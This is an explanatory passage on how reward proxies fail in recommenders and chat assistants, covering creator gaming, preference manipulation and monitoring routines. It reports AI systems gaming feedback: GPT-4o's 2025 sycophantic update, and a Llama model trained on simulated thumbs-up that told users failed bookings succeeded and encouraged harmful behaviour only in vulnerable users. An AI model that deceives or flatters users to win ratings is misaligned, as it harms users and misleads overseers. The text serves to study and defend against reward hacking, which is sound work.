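Suppose listeners who come back on day 7 are active on an average of 20 of the first 60 days, and other listeners on 5. A proxy based on this difference counts each extra day-7 visit as 15 active days. If a notification brings back another 4 percent of listeners on day 7, the predicted gain is 0.6 active days per listener. But these listeners came because of the notification, and if they don't return again, the real gain is 0.04. Eight weekly notifications with the same effect would add at most 0.32 days, before subtracting visits lost when people turn notifications off.

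The team can detect this by dividing each long experiment's effect on active days by its effect on the proxy. In the example, the ratio is at most 8 instead of 15. Sigerson and colleagues suggest comparing experiments that work through the same mechanism, so the team should do this separately for notifications, ranking changes and so on. They also warn that platforms usually end obviously bad changes early, which leaves less evidence on whether a proxy predicts losses than on whether it predicts gains.

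### Suppliers who adapt to the reward

Musicians and podcast makers can see what gets recommended and change what they make. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a contest between creators. Each creator chooses an amount of quality, q, and an amount of gaming, g, such as a sensational headline. In one version of the model,

engagement = q + g

cost to the creator = q + γg

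value to the user = q − g/t + α.

Gaming takes less effort than quality, so γ is below 1. The parameter t is the user's tolerance for gaming, and α is the value of content made with no effort. The platform shows the most engaging item whose value to the user is not negative, and the creator of that item earns 1.

Suppose t and α are both 1. A creator who makes no effort offers the user a value of 1. Adding one unit of gaming raises engagement with little effort and reduces that value to zero. Any more gaming would drive the user away unless the creator also improved the content, so a creator who wants 1.5 units of gaming needs 0.5 units of quality. The content with the most clickbait is therefore also the best made. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds whenever users have the same tolerance and gaming takes some effort.

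The table gives the averages that follow from the model with two creators and these values of t and α.

| How the platform chooses | Quality of the item shown | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| By engagement, gaming half as costly as quality | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| By engagement, gaming free | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| At random | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Choosing content by engagement is worse for users than choosing at random, because creators compete for engagement until their content has no value left for users. Quality is higher when gaming takes no effort, since creators then put all their effort into quality. Immorlica and colleagues take this as an argument for publishing ranking formulas, which would save creators the effort of working out how to game them. But the table shows that users gain nothing from the extra quality, because creators also game more, which cancels it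 out.

When users differ in their tolerance, choosing content by engagement can produce less engagement than choosing it by quality. Creators who can't please everyone each target one group. With many groups, each creator can win only a small share of users and so invests little. With two groups, users can be better or worse off than if content were chosen at random, depending on how far apart the groups are.

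Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link between gaming and quality in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users. They measured gaming by the anger readers saw in a tweet, and quality by its number of "favourites". The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the algorithmic feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is poor evidence for the link, because a favourite is itself a form of engagement, and angry tweets may attract favourites without being any better. The model also assumes that people can judge an item before they consume it. Clickbait often works because they can't, and creators then have less need to make up for gaming with quality.

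Later work on creator competition suggests that the best settings can change when creators respond. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2025) studies a platform that estimates each user's tastes from noisy ratings. A penalty, λ, pulls the estimates towards zero, which makes them more stable but less personal. The paper compares a fixed catalogue with one whose creators adjust their content to the estimated tastes. Under mild conditions, the best λ for users who prefer popular content is lower when creators adjust. It was also lower in every configuration tested on film ratings and Amazon reviews. A team that tunes λ on old logs treats the catalogue as fixed, and may therefore set λ too high.

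In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, Chen, Li and Preuss (2026) point out that exposure is also an incentive for creators. In their model, creators work harder when more people will see the result, and better content attracts more viewers. A platform that maximizes advertising revenue therefore shows some items that are worth less to viewers than the attention they take up. Creators below a certain ability get no exposure, while those just above it get a substantial amount. If the platform can also pay creators, then under a mild condition it motivates the weaker ones with exposure alone and the strongest ones with both exposure and money.

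A bandit that scores each recommendation by the listener's response leaves out the recommendation's effect on the future supply of music. A weak response to a newcomer's album therefore does not always mean that the reward has failed. However, a platform can also use this argument to excuse recommendations that mainly serve its advertising business.

An A/B test between users will usually miss suppliers' adaptation, because both groups see the same catalogue. The audio app could instead compare items by upload month. If clicks on recent items add fewer active days than clicks on older items did at the same age, suppliers may have learned to attract clicks without improving their items. New suppliers or a change in the audience could produce the same pattern, so the team should also listen to a sample of the items.

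### Users who change

A reward based on users' responses can rise because the system gives people what they want or because it changes what they want. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier research by Carroll and others has shown that recommender systems can have an incentive to influence users in harmful ways to get better feedback.

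Suppose a month of viral clips raises a listener's click rate on clips from 30 to 40 percent and lowers the rate at which they finish podcasts from 12 to 4 percent. Listeners finish 5 percent of clips, so clips now have the higher finish rate too. A team that checks only the latest log would conclude that the app had been right to show clips all along.

A longer horizon doesn't necessarily prevent manipulation. A bandit rewarded only for the immediate response gets no credit for changing a user's tastes, so any change is a side effect. Once the reward includes the user's future behaviour, a policy can earn more by making people easier to please or more dependent. Williams and colleagues cite theoretical work predicting that manipulation will be worst with long horizons. In their own exploratory experiments with up to ten steps, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, but they attribute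 this to unstable training.

The audio app can detect such changes with a holdout, a group of listeners kept off the current policy. For one week, it could choose arms at random for both the holdout and listeners who have had the policy for six months. The two groups were alike at the start and see the same mix of arms that week, so a difference in how they respond is an effect of the policy.

That test can't show whether the change is bad. Someone who has learned to enjoy jazz has also changed, and is probably glad of it. Judging a policy by users' original tastes would penalise it for welcome changes like this, while judging it by their new tastes would reward any change that makes them easier to satisfy. Williams and colleagues find that researchers have proposed several remedies, but that it is unclear whether any is sufficient without unrealistic assumptions. Asking people whether they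 are happy with how their listening has changed is imperfect, but it at least leaves the judgement to them.

### Chat assistants and the thumbs-up

Training a chat assistant on user feedback is also a contextual bandit problem, with far more arms, if the training scores one reply at a time. The conversation so far is the context, each possible reply is an arm, and the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down is the reward.

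The best-known failure began in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

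Adding a new term can do this even if the old one doesn't change. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 0.4 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs-up reward scores the flattering one 0.6 higher. If the thumbs-up reward is multiplied by a weight and added to the main reward, the flattering reply gets the higher total once that weight exceeds 0.67.

OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery and launched the model because the offline evaluations and A/B test were positive. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday. It later promised to block launches over concerns about behaviour even when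 A/B tests look good.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not publish a test of how much the thumbs-up reward contributed.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a chat model in production, gives more detail on why such signals mislead. Predicted thumbs-up agreed closely with the team's existing reward model when they compared versions, but it was unsuitable for direct optimisation, for four reasons:

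- Users often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the signal favours long answers over useful questions.
- They tend to give it at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries are common.
- The share of positive ratings differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict ratings from the type of task without judging quality.
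- Predictions depended too much on the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

The team kept the signal as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies but did not train the model to maximise it. This is a sensible compromise, because a flawed score does less damage when it only helps choose among a few replies.

### Harm to a small minority

Williams and colleagues simulated users with a language model and repeatedly trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the resulting thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. Llama behaved well in almost every case at first, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, Llama learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and rated that answer higher.

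In another setting, simulated users asked for support with problems such as drug use, and only some of them rewarded replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when those who did made up just 2 percent of users, the assistant learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged the behaviour only in them. A contextual bandit should do the same with such a reward, since it looks for the best arm in each context.

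The obvious remedies had mixed results. Adding standard safety data improved scores on safety benchmarks but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up as much as 75 percent of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations with another language model worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the assistant trained this way stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no problem, and when 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ from the original model's.

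No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues accept that some of the simulated feedback is unrealistic for most users. They argue that the result still matters if a small minority gives such feedback, which seems likely. It therefore helps to read conversations from the groups the model serves, because an average over all users can hide harm to 2 percent of them.

### Ratings given in hindsight

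If people rate a reply before they know how the advice turned out, the assistant can earn a good rating by making them too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing raters the consequences first. Since waiting for real consequences is slow and sometimes unethical, a language model simulates what the user would do and what would happen next. The assistant then can't improve its rating by exaggerating, as long as its reply doesn't affect the simulated facts.

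They compared this method with ordinary training on immediate ratings, with a language model as the rater. Then 200 people each shopped with one of the two assistants. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant which products met it. True utility was 0 if the person bought nothing and −1 if the product they bought failed the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

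| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants led to very different outcomes but almost the same immediate satisfaction, so a team that looked only at satisfaction would have seen no reason to prefer either. The task was unusually easy to simulate because it involved facts from a product list, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. Whether career advice works out depends on far more. Errors in the simulation would also affect the assistant, which would learn to recommend whatever turns out well in the simulator. Hindsight removes the incentive to mislead the rater, but the team still has to check the simulated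 outcomes against real ones.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a system that predicts several kinds of user behaviour at different times after a reply. If the assistant starts to exploit one of these signals, the team can see which one and penalise the exploitation. The paper contrasts this with an earlier system that learned from live traffic to predict a single positive reaction. That system improved results for users, but its designers had to balance the gain against pressure to exploit the reward. Other researchers have dropped the reward model and train the assistant on what it would have written with hindsight.

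### How bad it can get with few arms

So far the failures have been limited in scale. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable system that maximises a fixed reward for outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, meaning a result much worse than a system that knows nothing would achieve. A robot with random instructions falls over and does little harm, but a superintelligent robot with the wrong goal could rearrange the world to achieve it.

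Their main theorem gives the least information that a safe proxy must contain about what people really want:

bits required ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ b).

Here V is the safety threshold, and b is slightly above the value from maximising a reward unrelated to people's wishes. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with probabilities V and b. The attainability, p, is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face.

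For example, if V is 0.5 and b is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. It needs so many because the designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so it has to rank a huge number of them correctly.

The theorem assumes that the designers fix the proxy before the system learns about its environment, that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, and that what people want is unrelated to what is possible. Marklund and colleagues relax the second assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement would still be enormous in practice.

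The theorem gives little reason to expect a catastrophe from a small bandit with a fixed set of arms. If a bandit has four arms and the outcome is which arm a listener sees, it can bring about any of the four outcomes, so p is 1 and the bound is 2.3 bits, while naming the best arm takes only two bits. The team can also inspect every arm, and the worst the audio app's bandit can do is show the viral clip every time.

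The argument matters more as the set of options grows. Suppliers can fill a slot with things the team has never inspected, a chat assistant can write almost anything, and a policy that shapes users' habits for years affects much more than one slot. A team can then no longer rely on having checked every option, although this doesn't make a catastrophe likely for a recommender.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can be useful. One way to limit it is to choose the probabilities P that maximise

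λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀),

where P₀ is a safe starting policy and KL measures how far P has moved from it. For any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some λ do better than the starting point, provided that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others.

A bad proxy is still bad when the policy is limited. In the audio app, suppose P₀ shows the four arms equally often, which adds 0.064 active days per showing. With clicks as the reward and λ = 5, the app shows the clip 41 percent of the time and the gain falls to 0.055. That is worse than choosing at random but much better than always showing the clip, which adds 0.02. Limiting the policy mainly gives the team time to notice a mistake. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the reward as evidence comes in, but leave open when that would be enough to avoid catastrophe.

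### A routine for running a reward

The audio app's team can look for all of these failures with five measures that it sets up before launch.

A long holdout keeps some listeners on the previous reward. If the app has two million listeners and holds out 100,000, a difference of about 0.1 active days over 60 days is two standard errors, assuming a standard deviation of 15 days. The holdout should differ from other users only in the reward, but Sigerson and colleagues note that many long experiments accumulate further changes, which makes it hard to tell what caused the result. A bandit that learns only from the test group also has less data than it would after launch, while one that learns from everybody is influenced by the holdout.

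For a random slice of traffic, say 2 percent, the system chooses arms with equal probability and logs those probabilities. Once the bandit has settled on the podcast, this reduces the average over all traffic by about 0.0007 active days per showing. But the team keeps getting data on arms that the bandit has stopped showing, which it can use to evaluate other policies and to notice if the best arm has changed.

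The team can use the same slice to repeat the arm-level check from before launch. If the app makes five million recommendations a day, a 2 percent slice gives 25,000 showings per arm per day. The team needs 280,000 listeners per arm to distinguish the clip from the podcast, which takes about 11 days if no listener appears in the slice twice. It must then wait another 60 days for the active-days results. It could therefore run the check every quarter and whenever it adds a new kind of content. The slice is too small to distinguish the podcast from the playlist in that time, but confusing those two would do much less harm.

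Guardrail metrics are measures outside the reward that a change must not make much worse. For the audio app, they might include dismissals, notification opt-outs, survey answers and the income of small suppliers. The team should break them down by group. If a policy starts to harm half of the users in a group that makes up 2 percent of the total, the overall rate of harm rises by only one percentage point. But more metrics mean more false alarms. With 20 independent guardrails, each tested at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent, so the team should investigate a single small breach instead of automatically withdrawing the change.

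Finally, the team should write down in advance when it will withdraw the reward, because it is easy to explain away bad news about a system that everybody has worked on for months. For the audio app, the rule might be to restore the previous reward if either of two things happens:

- At a planned check after three, six or twelve months, the holdout is ahead by more than 0.1 active days and the confidence interval excludes zero.
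- The arm that the reward ranks first turns out to be clearly the worst for active days.

Fixing the dates of the checks prevents the team from checking every day until chance produces a bad result. It also protects good changes that take time to work, like YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos, which reduced watch time for the first few weeks. The rule should also name someone who can stop the system between planned checks if complaints or expert judgement alone point to serious harm.

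The previous policy also has to be ready to run. OpenAI's full rollback took about a day, but a team that has overwritten its old policy would have to retrain it before rolling back.
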